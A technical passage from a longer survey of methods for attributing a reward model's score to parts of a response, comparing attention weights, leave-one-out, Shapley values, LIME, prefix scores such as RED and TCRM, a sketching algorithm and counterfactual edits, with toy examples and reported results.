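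Attention Based Credit avoids the usual attention sink because it drops the prompt before rescaling. But if the sink takes 95 percent of the weight, the method divides the score using at most the remaining 5 percent, and you can't see this from the rescaled shares.

With a scalar head, we can do better than the raw weight. Apart from the normalization before the scalar head, what a last-layer head adds directly to the score from position i is

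α_i · (w·f(h_i)),

with w the weights of the scalar head. This number has a sign. If w·f(h_i) is 6 for "Paris" and −4 for the insult, weights of 0.2 and 0.3 give contributions of 1.2 and −1.2. The library that Nadaf built already stores each layer's attention output at the last token, which combines all heads and positions. Splitting it by position would also require the weights and the transformed vectors.

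Even this would describe only one layer's attention, and every layer adds to the final hidden state. A large weight on a long vector in an earlier layer can have no net effect, because later layers may cancel what it added.

### A position is not a word

By the last layer, the hidden state at a position also contains information from earlier words. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) traced this in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of text-generating models, in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. When the smallest GPT-2 completed short film reviews, attention heads copied sentiment from the adjective and the verb to a later occurrence of the word "movie". Attention heads then copied it to the last position, both from "movie" and from the original words.

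Tigges and colleagues also found a direction in a model's hidden states that represents sentiment. Removing it while the model classified real film reviews eliminated 76 percent of the model's above-chance accuracy. Commas accounted for 36 percentage points of that loss, although a comma expresses no sentiment.

A heavily weighted comma may therefore have a vector too short to matter, or it may hold a summary of the preceding clause. In the example, some or all of the comma's 0.5 points might be due to "Paris". Tigges and colleagues didn't study reward models, but similar summaries seem likely there because a reward model also has to combine its judgement of a whole text at the last token.

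### Attention in an actual reward model

*Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (Zang, 2025) examines a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons. Zang divided each test sequence, a prompt and a response, into ten equal parts and kept a running total of the attention from beginning to end. The total rose steadily in cases the model judged correctly but jumped in the later parts in cases it misjudged. Zang concludes that too much attention to late tokens causes errors.

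The data don't establish that late attention causes the errors, because difficult comparisons could produce both. Zang also masked the text progressively from the front and found that accuracy held until about 80 percent was masked. But each sequence begins with the prompt, which both responses share, so masking it removes little that distinguishes them. Zang's explanation is that one-directional attention prevents interaction with earlier tokens, but it blocks only later tokens, so the last token can attend to the entire text.

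Zang then trained a reward model to imitate the attention of a BERT-style network that processes both responses together. With GPT-4o as the judge, language models trained with this reward model beat those trained with a standard one in 61 to 66 percent of comparisons, excluding ties. This is better evidence that attention patterns matter, although the extra training objective could have changed much else in the network.

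### The 2019 dispute

Researchers had argued about whether attention explains a model's predictions years before Attention Based Credit. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text classifiers and question-answering models. These were mainly recurrent networks, which process words in sequence, with one attention layer just before the output. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the attention should change the prediction.

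Neither was consistently true. They ranked words by attention and by the effect of removing each word, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ was 0.34 for film reviews and as low as 0.06 for one class of newsgroup posts. They used the absolute sizes of the effects, so attention's lack of a sign can't explain the weak agreement. Mixing between positions probably explains part of it, since τ was about 0.375 higher on average in models that process each word separately before the attention layer.

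Jain and Wallace also often found very different attention weights that led to the same prediction. In one negative review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the altered weights were highest on "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that these altered weights prove little. A network learns its attention together with its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text and kept the other parameters fixed. An average film review has 179 weights and the output is one number, so many sets of weights will give the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation," so the existence of another explanation does not make the original false.

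They also showed that the learned weights contain information about which words matter, by giving them to a simpler classifier that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.905 with the learned weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to imitate the original model's predictions while attending differently.

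But Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the results showing that attention correlated only weakly with the effect of removing a word. These results matter most for reward models, because a developer looking for shortcuts wants to know how the score would change if a passage were different.

### Attention as an input to a predictor

Attention can contain useful information even if averaging the heads is a poor way to extract it. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, developed a method called AT2 that learns how much to rely on each head. Token i's attribution is

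A_i = Σ_h θ_h α_hi,

where α_hi is the weight that head h puts on token i, the sum runs over the heads in all layers, and θ_h is a coefficient that stays the same for every text.

To fit the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples and made 32 altered versions of each, hiding each input token with probability one half. For each version, they recorded the probability that the model would still generate its original output. They then chose the coefficients so that, within each example, the summed attributions of the visible tokens correlated as strongly as possible with the log-odds of that output. Fitting takes about 64,000 forward passes, but the coefficients can then be applied to a new text without hiding any of its tokens.

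In tests on three text-generating models of up to 8 billion parameters, AT2 predicted the effects of removals about as well as a separate regression for each text. Each regression had one coefficient per token or sentence and was fitted to between 32 and 256 random removals from its text. AT2 consistently beat gradient sizes and a plain average over all attention heads, and the average did especially poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. Fast implementations of attention often don't store the weights, but even when the weights had to be recomputed, AT2 took less than half as long as a forward pass.

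*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter et al., 2026) adapts this approach to classifiers that choose among fixed answers without writing any text. It trains a predictor, also called Jevidence, to estimate the leave-one-out effect, which is the fall in the chosen answer's probability when one sentence or table row is deleted. The predictor uses attention from the last position and the average attention from several positions just before it. Those earlier positions accounted for the largest part of its advantage over AT2, which suggests that the last position's attention alone misses a good deal of useful information.

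The choice of target matters when passages are redundant. In the toy scorer, each of the two redundant courtesies adds 2 points when the other is missing and nothing otherwise. A regression on random removals gives each courtesy 1 point, because the other is missing half the time. Leave-one-out gives both 0. Jevidence still found duplicate evidence better than leave-one-out did, probably because one set of coefficients is fitted to all 44,747 training questions and can't reproduce every such zero.

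"Better" here means closer to human judgement. Cheng and colleagues wanted to find passages relevant to the question, whether or not they influenced the model, and tested the rankings against evidence that people had marked for 3,279 questions. For 20 of 24 models, Jevidence ranked a marked passage first more often than leave-one-out did. It often found the right evidence even when the model's answer was wrong. That is useful for citations, but an explanation of a reward model should be faithful to what influenced the score, as well as plausible to people.

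### Fitting a predictor to a scalar head

Some of the classifiers that Cheng and colleagues tested have a learned decision head at the last position, much like a reward model. To fit a similar predictor to a reward model's scalar head, a developer would remove random spans from a few thousand responses, keep the prompt and formatting tokens in place, and record the scores. Liu and colleagues measured 0.069 seconds per forward pass. At that speed, 64,000 scorings would take about 74 minutes, though a large reward model would need longer.

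The arbitrary zero doesn't affect a correlation within one response, because adding a constant to the response's scores leaves it unchanged. The correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the scores either, so the developer would have to convert the attributions back into score points afterwards.

The sign of a token's effect is harder to estimate from attention weights. A head's coefficient in AT2 can be negative, but it is the same for every text, so a head that attends to tone would push the attributions of a compliment and an insult in the same direction. Using α_i · (w·f(h_i)) as the input instead of α_i might fix this for the last layer. Some current models also don't have ordinary attention weights in every layer. Qwen3.6-27B has them in only 16 layers, because the others use linear attention.

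To test the predictor, one would check whether it forecasts score changes for unseen responses. Nobody appears to have fitted such a predictor to a scalar reward model. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gets token-level credit from gradients, as Wu and colleagues do. *ASTERISM* (2026) surveys ways to divide a reward among tokens and still lists the reward model's attention weights in the form that Chan and colleagues used.

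## What happens to the score when words are removed?

The most direct way to find out whether a word matters is to take it out and score the response again. The leave-one-out value of token i is

L_i = r(x, y) − r(x, y without i),

so a positive value means that the token was raising the score. The calculation needs nothing but scores, which makes it usable on a reward model whose weights are secret. The arbitrary zero cancels. And unlike a gradient estimate, a leave-one-out value assumes nothing about how the score behaves between the two texts.

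When a word is removed from a reward model's input, the sign of the score change is worth keeping, because a developer usually wants to know whether the word raises or lowers the score. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) deletes one prompt word at a time and measures the change in the average log-probability of a language model's original response. It drops the sign because a change in either direction shows that the response depends on the word.

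### Four meanings of "without"

A reward model can't score an absence. It scores some other text, which usually differs from the original in more than the missing word.

Deleting a word joins the words on either side of it, which can make the sentence ungrammatical. If the response is "The capital is not Lyon", deleting "not" leaves a fluent but false sentence, while deleting "capital" leaves "The is not Lyon". Both deletions may lower the score, but the second drop could be mostly a penalty for bad grammar. Deletion also shortens the response. If a reward model adds 0.01 points for every token of length, deleting a 30-token sentence removes 0.3 points, so the sentence gets that much credit regardless of its content.

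Masking leaves the token in the input but stops the other positions from attending to it. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) shows that this gives the remaining tokens the same hidden states as deletion would, except that they keep their original positions. Masking therefore avoids the shift in position that deletion causes, but the remaining text is still ungrammatical.

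Replacing a removed word with a neutral token preserves the response's length and the positions of the other words, but the reward model may also score the filler. In *SCAR*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide a reward model's score among pieces of a response and fill the gaps left by removed pieces with empty spaces. They describe this as a practical approximation of the ideal method, which would keep the remaining pieces fixed, have the language model write the missing ones, and average the scores.

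That last option, infilling, mostly preserves grammar, and it can preserve length if the filler is as long as the original. But it measures how much better a passage is than what would probably have stood in its place. For example, a toy response with a courteous opening, a fact and no closing scores 2.5, and deleting the opening lowers the score by 2 points. If a language model fills the gap with another courtesy nine times out of ten, the average score after infilling is 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.3, so the opening gets only 0.2. Infilling can therefore hide a shortcut that nearly every plausible answer uses.

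| | Length | Grammar | Positions of later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Shorter | Often broken | Shift |
| Attention masking | Fewer readable tokens | Often broken | Fixed |
| Neutral token | Same | Broken, with visible filler | Fixed |
| Infilling | Similar | Mostly intact | Fixed only if the filler is equally long |

None of the four variants is correct in general, so it seems sensible to compute the values in at least two ways and distrust the result for any passage whose value changes sign. Removing whole sentences also helps, because what remains is usually grammatical. The formatting tokens at the end should stay in every variant.

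### When several passages do the same job

Even when words are removed cleanly, leave-one-out can miss the effect of redundant words. For the full toy response, the leave-one-out values are 0, 0 and 0.5, as before. They add up to 0.5, although the response scores 2.5 points more than an empty one. The missing 2 points are lost only when both courtesies are deleted, and leave-one-out deletes only one at a time.

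Leave-one-out can also assign too much credit. Suppose a response gets 2 extra points only if it contains both a claim and the evidence for it. Deleting either one lowers the score by 2 points, so leave-one-out assigns 2 points to each, a total of 4 for an effect of 2.

*Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (Moehle, Boyd and Ang, 2021) describes the same problem in finance, where the mathematics is identical. The paper simulates an investment strategy with seven features that can each be on or off. Leave-one-out mostly underestimated each feature's contribution, because removing one feature made little difference while the other six were on. Turning on each feature alone mostly overestimated the contributions. The toy scorer behaves the same way. Adding each part alone to an empty response gives 2, 2 and 0.5 points, or 4.5 in total.

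Long responses can be redundant. A polite answer, for example, may be polite in several places. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) removed important sentences one by one from long texts that language models had scored for teaching quality. For a RoBERTa model, removing the most important sentence changed the prediction by 0.007 on average, and removing the top ten changed it by 0.053. For the larger of two BERT models, the changes were 0.080 and 0.329. These aren't reward models, and the figures don't measure redundancy, because removing ten sentences should change the prediction more than removing one even if the sentences don't interact.

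To measure redundancy between two passages i and j, one can compare the joint removal with the separate ones:

L_ij − L_i − L_j,

where L_ij is the drop in score when both go. For the two courtesies this is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2. For the claim and its evidence it is 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, and for passages that don't interact it is 0. A response of 20 sentences has 190 pairs, so the check is affordable for sentences but not for the individual tokens of a long answer. It also misses redundancy among three or more passages: if a response is polite in three places, deleting any two may still cost nothing.

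### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value handles larger groups by considering every possible combination. Imagine building the response by adding its parts in some order, and crediting each part with the change in score when it arrives. The Shapley value is a part's average credit over all orders. For N parts,

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where S runs over every set of parts that leaves out i, |S| is the number of parts in S, and v(S) is the score of a response that contains only those parts. The factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S arrive before i.

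For the opening in the toy response, there are four such sets.

| Already present | Share of orders | Gain from adding the opening |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 2 |
| Fact | 1/6 | 2 |
| Closing | 1/6 | 0 |
| Closing and fact | 1/3 | 0 |

The average gain is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1. The closing also gets 1 by symmetry, and the fact gets 0.5 because adding it always raises the score by 0.5. The two courtesies split the credit because each is added before the other in half of the orders, and whichever is added first raises the score by 2 points.

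Moehle and colleagues list four desirable properties of an attribution method. The attributions and the baseline add up to the full score, the baseline is the score with every part absent, and interchangeable parts get equal credit. If the scorer changes so that a part never adds less than before, that part's attribution also doesn't fall. Only the Shapley value has all four properties. Integrated gradients can still give different attributions, because this uniqueness result applies only when each part is either fully present or fully absent.

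Cao and colleagues set v to 0 for an empty response so that the attributions add up to the raw score. But this makes the attributions depend on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. Suppose someone adds 10 to every score of the toy model and still sets v to 0 for the empty response. The first part added then gets an extra 10 points, whichever part it is. Each part comes first in a third of the orders, so the attributions become 4.33, 4.33 and 3.83. The courtesies no longer look much more important than the fact. Using the reward model's actual score for an empty response avoids this problem.

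A harder problem is that most of the texts scored for the Shapley average are fragments. Every size of S from 0 to N − 1 carries the same total weight, 1/N, so about half of the weight falls on texts missing more than half of the response. People rarely compare such texts when they produce training data for reward models. Leave-one-out stays much closer to real responses, so it makes sense to report both Shapley and leave-one-out values.

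Computing exact Shapley values for N parts requires scoring all 2^N combinations of them. At the 0.069 seconds per forward pass that Liu and colleagues measured, 10 sentences would take just over a minute, 20 sentences about 20 hours, and 500 tokens longer than the age of the universe. Cao and colleagues therefore treat each token as a part only in very short responses. They divide medium-length responses into grammatical phrases and long ones into sentences. They also use Owen values, which are related to Shapley values but use combinations within only one group of neighbouring parts at a time, with every other group added or removed as a whole.

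Sampling orders at random also saves computation. The gains in each sampled order add up to exactly the full difference in score, so their averages do too. Moehle and colleagues tried sampling individual gains instead of whole orders. In an example with 10 features, this was more accurate for the same number of evaluations, but the attributions must be rescaled to add up to the full difference.

### Fitting a line to random removals

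LIME, a general method for explaining a model's predictions, removes random sets of tokens and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, apply it to reward models, as a source of token-level rewards. The formula is

g(z) = φ₀ + Σ_i φ_i z_i,

where z_i is 1 if token i is present and 0 if it is missing. The fit chooses the coefficients to minimise

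Σ_z π(z) [ r(z) − g(z) ]² + a penalty for complexity,

in which r(z) is the reward model's score for the altered response and π(z) is a weight. LIME gives more weight to versions that are close to the original. The coefficient φ_i is the token's attribution.

The choice of weights matters a lot when passages are redundant. Suppose each missing part of the toy response multiplies a version's weight by k, and the penalty is zero. The best-fitting coefficient for each courtesy is then 2k/(1 + k), while the fact's coefficient is 0.5 for any k.

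| Weight factor k for each missing part | Opening | Closing | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all versions count equally) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| close to 0 | close to 0 | close to 0 | 0.5 |

With equal weights, the result matches the Shapley values. As k shrinks, the result approaches leave-one-out, because only the versions with a single missing part still carry much weight. Below k = 1/3, the fact gets a higher attribution than each courtesy. Two people could run LIME on the same reward model and response and disagree about which passage matters most, only because they used different weights that neither reported.

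One version of SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, fixes the weights to a particular set that Koo and colleagues call the Shapley kernel. With enough samples, the coefficients then equal the Shapley values. Whichever weights are used, the fit has N + 1 unknowns, so without a penalty it needs at least N + 1 scored versions, as many as leave-one-out. A penalty allows fewer by assuming something simple, for example that most tokens don't affect the score.

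The quality of the fit is worth publishing. With equal weights, the formula for the toy scorer predicts 3 for the full response and 0.5 for the empty one, but the true scores are 2.5 and 0. Both predictions are 0.5 too high, an error large enough to show that the tokens interact.

### Scoring the response as it unfolds

All the methods so far score many altered texts. Prefix scores require only one forward pass. In most reward models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the hidden state at token k is the same whether or not anything follows. Applying the scalar head at every position therefore gives the score s_k of each prefix, meaning the response cut off after token k. The attribution of token k is the change it brings:

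d_k = s_k − s_{k−1}.

With s₀ as the output for the prompt alone, the intermediate terms cancel in the sum:

(s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + … + (s_N − s_{N−1}) = s_N − s₀.

So the differences add up to the final score minus the prompt's, and any constant in the scores drops out.

Suppose that each prefix score of the toy response is the score it would get if it stopped at that point. The scores are 0 for the prompt alone, 2 after the opening, 2.5 after the fact and 2.5 after the closing. Each part is credited with the change in score it produces, so the opening gets 2, the fact 0.5 and the closing 0. The closing gets nothing only because it comes after the opening, which is already courteous. If all the courtesy were in the last line, that line would get the 2 points.

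Moehle and colleagues call this sequential attribution and reject it as unfair for that reason. The other methods differ from it only in the order they assume. Leave-one-out treats every part as if it were added last, and the Shapley value averages over all orders. But reading order does match the order in which a language model writes, so prefix differences are more natural as training rewards than as explanations.

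*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses prefix differences in this way, with an unmodified reward model. In its example, a user asks whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse. The response begins with "Yes" and then repeats the answer in a full sentence, and "Yes" gets the largest share. Deleting "Yes" would probably change the score very little, because the rest still answers the question.

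Three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters were each trained twice with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, once with the ordinary reward at the end and once with RED. The table gives the average reward score and how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the model before reinforcement learning.

| Task and model | Score, PPO | Score, with RED | GPT-4 wins, PPO | GPT-4 wins, with RED |
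|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA | 1.455 | 3.475 | 33.5% | 59.5% |
| Questions, Llama 3 | 3.965 | 5.625 | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Questions, Qwen2.5 | 4.155 | 4.504 | 28.5% | 33.5% |
| Summaries, LLaMA | 0.218 | 0.222 | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| Summaries, Llama 3 | 1.883 | 1.986 | 79.0% | 78.5% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 | 0.623 | 1.668 | 61.5% | 67.0% |

The reward score rose every time, but GPT-4's judgments were more mixed. For Llama 3 on questions, wins rose, but losses also rose from 25.5 to 31.5 percent, so the lead over the starting model hardly changed. The attention-based rewards of Chan and colleagues did worse than ordinary PPO on questions, scoring −0.428 for LLaMA.

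Li and colleagues also added random noise to the token rewards, as large as the natural variation among the rewards in each response, and adjusted the last token's reward to keep the total the same. Training with these noisy rewards still beat the ordinary method. This supports RED as a training technique, but it also means the gains are weak evidence that each word got the right share of the reward.

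### Reward models and unfinished responses

The obvious objection to RED is that reward models are trained to score only complete responses. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model can minimise the Bradley–Terry loss while giving unfinished responses any scores, because the loss contains only the scores of complete ones. For instance, the model could output 0 at every token until the last, and RED would then assign the whole score to the final token.

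Real networks need not behave like this worst case, because the same weights produce the outputs at every position. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* measures how meaningful the intermediate outputs are by cutting both responses in a pair in half and checking whether the better response has the higher prefix score. An ordinary reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B picked the better response 92.6 percent of the time from complete texts and 51.1 percent from halves, where guessing would give 50. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because the first half may not reveal which response is better, but models trained with other methods were far more accurate on the same halves.

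The prefix scores also changed sharply between consecutive tokens. The average squared change was 9.18, so a typical step was about 3 points. A 3-point margin between two complete responses would imply a 95 percent chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one. Attributions that vary this much at ordinary words are mostly noise.

Retraining a reward model to score prefixes requires deciding what a prefix's score should mean. Rashid and colleagues train on pairs of prefixes and assume that each has the same label as its full response, so the difference between their scores reflects how likely one prefix is to lead to the preferred answer. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes the score of the best possible completion. Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), the method in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, uses the average final score across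 possible completions of the prefix.

The choice also affects the attributions. Suppose responses to a certain prompt always open and close politely and include the correct fact 80 percent of the time.

| Meaning of a prefix score | Prompt alone | Opening | Closing | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score if the response stopped here | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average final score | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Best possible final score | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

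The first column of numbers is a score, and the other three are attributions. When attributions are based on the average score over possible completions, the courtesies get nothing because they were expected, which hides the scorer's reliance on them as its main shortcut. When attributions are based on the best possible score, no token can get a positive value, because adding text can only rule out completions. These attributions therefore show where a response went wrong but not what it did well.

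### Training every token to predict the final score

TCRM keeps the usual network and comparison data and adds two terms to the loss for each response. With r as the final score, they are

lookahead: Σ_k (s_k − r)², and smoothness: Σ_k (s_{k−1} − s_k)².

The lookahead term pulls every prefix score towards the final score. Because a prefix can continue in many ways with different final scores, minimising the squared error pulls its score towards their mean. The smoothness term pulls each prefix score towards the next one, on the assumption that most tokens add little information. In both terms, training treats the later score as fixed, so that the final score doesn't drift towards earlier scores based on less text. The weights are small, at 0.01 for lookahead and 0.1 for smoothness.

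The main experiment used a public set of about 80,000 comparisons, with a tenth held out for testing.

| Base model | Full responses, ordinary | Full responses, TCRM | First halves, ordinary | First halves, TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 84.2% | 48.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 86.5% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 90.4% | 52.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 88.9% |
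| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 92.5% | 51.1% | 84.7% |

Accuracy on full responses barely changed, but accuracy on half responses rose a lot, especially in the larger models. For Llama, the average squared step fell from 9.18 to 0.06, so a typical step shrank from about 3 points to about a quarter of a point.

The attributions also became easier to read. One response listing the first ten Fibonacci numbers had 10 in place of 8. TCRM's prefix score dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered over the correct ones that followed, while the ordinary model's scores were too noisy to show the mistake. When the prompt asked for the capital of Italy, the score for "It is Rome" dropped over the first words and recovered at "Rome".

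In a larger test, models had to find the first wrong step in mathematical solutions. A TCRM model trained on mathematics without step labels reached an average F1 score of 44.9 out of 100. Attention-based credit on the same network reached 24.7. This is one of the few direct comparisons of two attribution methods on one reward model, although the model had been trained for prefix scores, not attention shares. A TCRM model trained on general preferences reached only 23.7, so the method needs suitable training data. The best model trained with step labels reached 78.3.

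The prefix scores are still only approximate averages. When a prefix score was high, the final score tended to be even higher, which suggests that the predictions are too cautious. The score also often jumps sharply at the marker that ends the response, because until that marker appears the response could still add an error or a correction. However, this attributes part of the score to a token with no content.

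The main drawback of TCRM for auditing an existing reward model is that it explains a different model. Two models can rank responses the same way nearly all the time and still rely on different features. A developer can avoid this problem by training with TCRM from the start and using that model for the rewards as well. The same network can also serve as PPO's value model, which cut peak memory by 27 percent in one setup without a significant loss of quality in the resulting language model.

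### The price of each method

The table compares the methods for a response of N tokens. The toy results for prefix scores assume that each prefix is scored as if the response ended there.

| Method | Forward passes | Opening, closing, fact |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | N + 1 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2^N | 1, 1, 0.5 |
| Shapley values from M sampled orders | up to M(N − 1) + 2 | 1, 1, 0.5 on average |
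| LIME with K random removals | K + 1 | depends on the weights |
| Prefix scores | 1 | 2, 0, 0.5 |

Leave-one-out takes less computation than you'd expect from its row in the table, because removing a token doesn't affect the hidden states before it. A program can store those states and recompute only what follows, which saves about half the work. Leaving out each of 20 sentences in turn takes 21 passes, or about a second and a half at Liu and colleagues' speed. The computation becomes an obstacle only for single tokens in long texts.

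In November 2026, Liaw and colleagues published an algorithm that estimates all the leave-one-out values together. They give each token a dial w_i that runs from 0 (present) to 1 (fully masked). The model's output is then a function φ(w), and token i's removal corresponds to turning its dial to 1 while the others stay at 0. A Taylor series, which extrapolates from the slopes and curvatures at the full text, approximates the result:

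φ(only token i removed) ≈ φ(0) + (slope for i) + ½ H_ii + higher-order terms.

One backward pass gives every slope exactly, and stopping there would be a gradient estimate. H_ii is an entry on the diagonal of the Hessian, which for 10,000 tokens is a table of 100 million numbers. The algorithm avoids building this table by multiplying it by a list g of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Backpropagation can do this without ever writing the table out. Multiplying entry i of the result by g_i gives

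g_i (Hg)_i = H_ii g_i² + Σ_{j≠i} H_ij g_i g_j.

On average, g_i² is 1 and g_i g_j is 0 for i ≠ j, so only H_ii remains. A single random list, called a sketch, therefore gives a noisy estimate for every token at once, and averaging several sketches reduces the noise. Using complex random numbers extends the method to higher-order terms. The algorithm also estimates which tokens have the noisiest results and computes their leave-one-out values directly.

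The guarantee depends on a condition called stability, which limits how strongly many tokens can act together. Roughly, the terms of order r in the Taylor series must have a total size of at most C/4^r, for some constant C. If so, with 99 percent probability every estimate is within εC of the true leave-one-out value. The number of model evaluations grows in proportion to √log(1/ε)/ε, so halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles the number. It doesn't depend on the length of the text. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm restricted to this kind of evaluation can do better by more than a constant factor.

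The constants in the proof are large, however. For ε = 1/16, they give about 19,500 evaluations, each of which takes more computation than a forward pass. The algorithm runs ordinary leave-one-out on any text with fewer tokens than that, so the guarantee saves no computation for a typical response of a few hundred tokens, although far fewer sketches may be enough in practice.

In a small experiment, Liaw and colleagues gave a Llama model with 1 billion parameters 12 short passages, one of which contained the answer to a question, and measured the log-probability of the model's reply. They calculated the exact effect of removing the key passage and estimated the rest with 8 sketches per trial. The estimates varied less than those of an earlier sketching method, and the size of the Taylor terms fell over the first four orders, as stability requires. Liaw and colleagues note that direct removal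 may be faster for 12 passages.

Nobody has tested the algorithm on a reward model, and stability could fail there. It fails for the toy response whose only courtesy is an opening so effusive that a = 2. Turning the opening's dial up slightly doesn't change the score, so every term of the Taylor series is zero, yet removing the opening completely lowers the score by 2 points. A reward model whose score levels off sharply once a response is polite enough would cause the same failure. Comparing a few of the estimates with actual removals would reveal the failure.

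## What do counterfactual edits show about a score?

Removing words often leaves a text that nobody would write. A counterfactual edit is a fluent rewrite that changes one property of a response, such as its politeness, and aims to keep the rest. The reward model scores both versions, and the difference

r(x, y with the property) − r(x, y without it)

estimates the effect of the property on the score. As with leave-one-out, the arbitrary zero cancels and the test needs only scores.

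A counterfactual edit can reveal effects that leave-one-out misses, because it can change a property that is spread over many words. Rewriting the full toy response in a neutral tone removes both courtesies at once and lowers the score by 2 points, even though leave-one-out assigns 0 to each courtesy. The edit doesn't show which words account for the 2 points.

### Edits that flip a preference

Jiang and colleagues use edits to explain why a reward model scores one response above another. For each comparison, GPT-4o rewrites the higher-scoring response to make it worse and the lower-scoring one to make it better, once for each of 15 attributes: avoiding an answer, appropriateness, assertiveness, clarity, coherence, complexity, correctness, engagement, harmlessness, helpfulness, informativeness, neutrality, relevance, sensitivity (to private information) and verbosity.

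Each rewrite takes two prompts. In the first, GPT-4o lists the words in the response that are relevant to each attribute. In the second, it changes the response along one attribute, centring the changes on those words. The listed words keep the edits local. On comparisons about harmlessness, leaving them out of the second prompt raised the average word-level edit distance from 0.65 to 0.81. But confining the changes strictly to the listed words made it harder to find edits that reverse the reward model's preference.

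The method then sorts the edits by whether they flip the preference. Jiang and colleagues call edits that flip it counterfactuals and edits that don't semifactuals, and they treat attributes that produce flips as more relevant to the preference. In one example, a user asks for advice about a school exam. Making the better answer vague lowered its score but left it above the other response, while making it encourage cheating dropped it below.

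That reading needs care because a flip depends on the margin as well as the edit. A 0.1-point drop in score will flip a margin of 0.05, but a 3-point drop won't flip a margin of 4. Jiang and colleagues also point out that the semifactuals include both edits that moved the score in the expected direction but not far enough and edits that moved it the wrong way. The change in score is therefore worth reporting alongside the flip.

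Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 150 comparisons from each of three datasets: the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of HH-RLHF, and HelpSteer2. They used three small reward models, two with 0.4 billion parameters and one with 1.4 billion. They compared the method with Polyjuice, an older rewriting tool built on GPT-2, and with GPT-4o instructed to alter the text at random. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which at least one edit flipped the preference.

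| Dataset | Method | Editing the higher-scoring response | Editing the lower-scoring response | Flips found on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Polyjuice | 74 | 40 | 26 |
| | Random rewriting | 64 | 38 | 22 |
| | 15 attributes | 76 | 85 | 69 |
| Helpfulness | Polyjuice | 97 | 14 | 13 |
| | Random rewriting | 84 | 23 | 21 |
| | 15 attributes | 81 | 98 | 80 |
| HelpSteer2 | Random rewriting | 86 | 5 | 4 |
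| | 15 attributes | 83 | 39 | 33 |

The three methods do about equally well in the first column of numbers because almost any edit can make a good response worse. The attribute method's advantage comes from improving bad responses, which the other two methods were not instructed to do. The table is therefore good evidence that directed edits find more flips, but much weaker evidence that these 15 attributes are the right ones. All the methods had trouble improving the lower-scoring response enough to flip the preference in HelpSteer2, where responses run to about 800 words and the researchers had kept only pairs in which one response was better on every rated aspect.

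The second prompt tells GPT-4o which response scored higher and asks for a better or worse response overall, as well as a change in the named attribute. A rewrite that is supposed to be less clear may therefore be worse in other ways.

Still, the flips can reveal differences between models that prefer the same response. Two of the reward models have the same architecture but different training data, and both preferred a refusal to identify a phone number's owner over an attempt to do so. Edits to the refusal's manner, such as its appropriateness and assertiveness, flipped the first model's preference. The second model's preference flipped only when edits changed how the response handled private information or how informative it was. This fits the second model's training data, which included the harmlessness comparisons.

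The cleanest result came from a follow-up in which the edit added only two words and kept the text fluent, so little else could explain a difference in score. Jiang and colleagues had noticed that some scores rose when an edit inserted "the hell" into a reply such as "What do you mean?" They collected 110 such pairs and counted how often each reward model scored the rude version higher. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did so 75 percent of the time, and the two smaller ones did so 51 and 56 percent of the time. Two models with 8 billion parameters did so 30 and 15 percent of the time, and the lower figure is for the Skywork model that Nadaf analyzes.

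### Rewriting twice

Most edits change more than the intended attribute. A language model asked to make a review more positive will probably correct the spelling as well. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that good reward models are biased towards the styles of particular language models, so passing a response through a rewriter could change its score whatever the instruction was. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, call ideal counterfactual texts intractable and treat a language model's rewrites as approximations.

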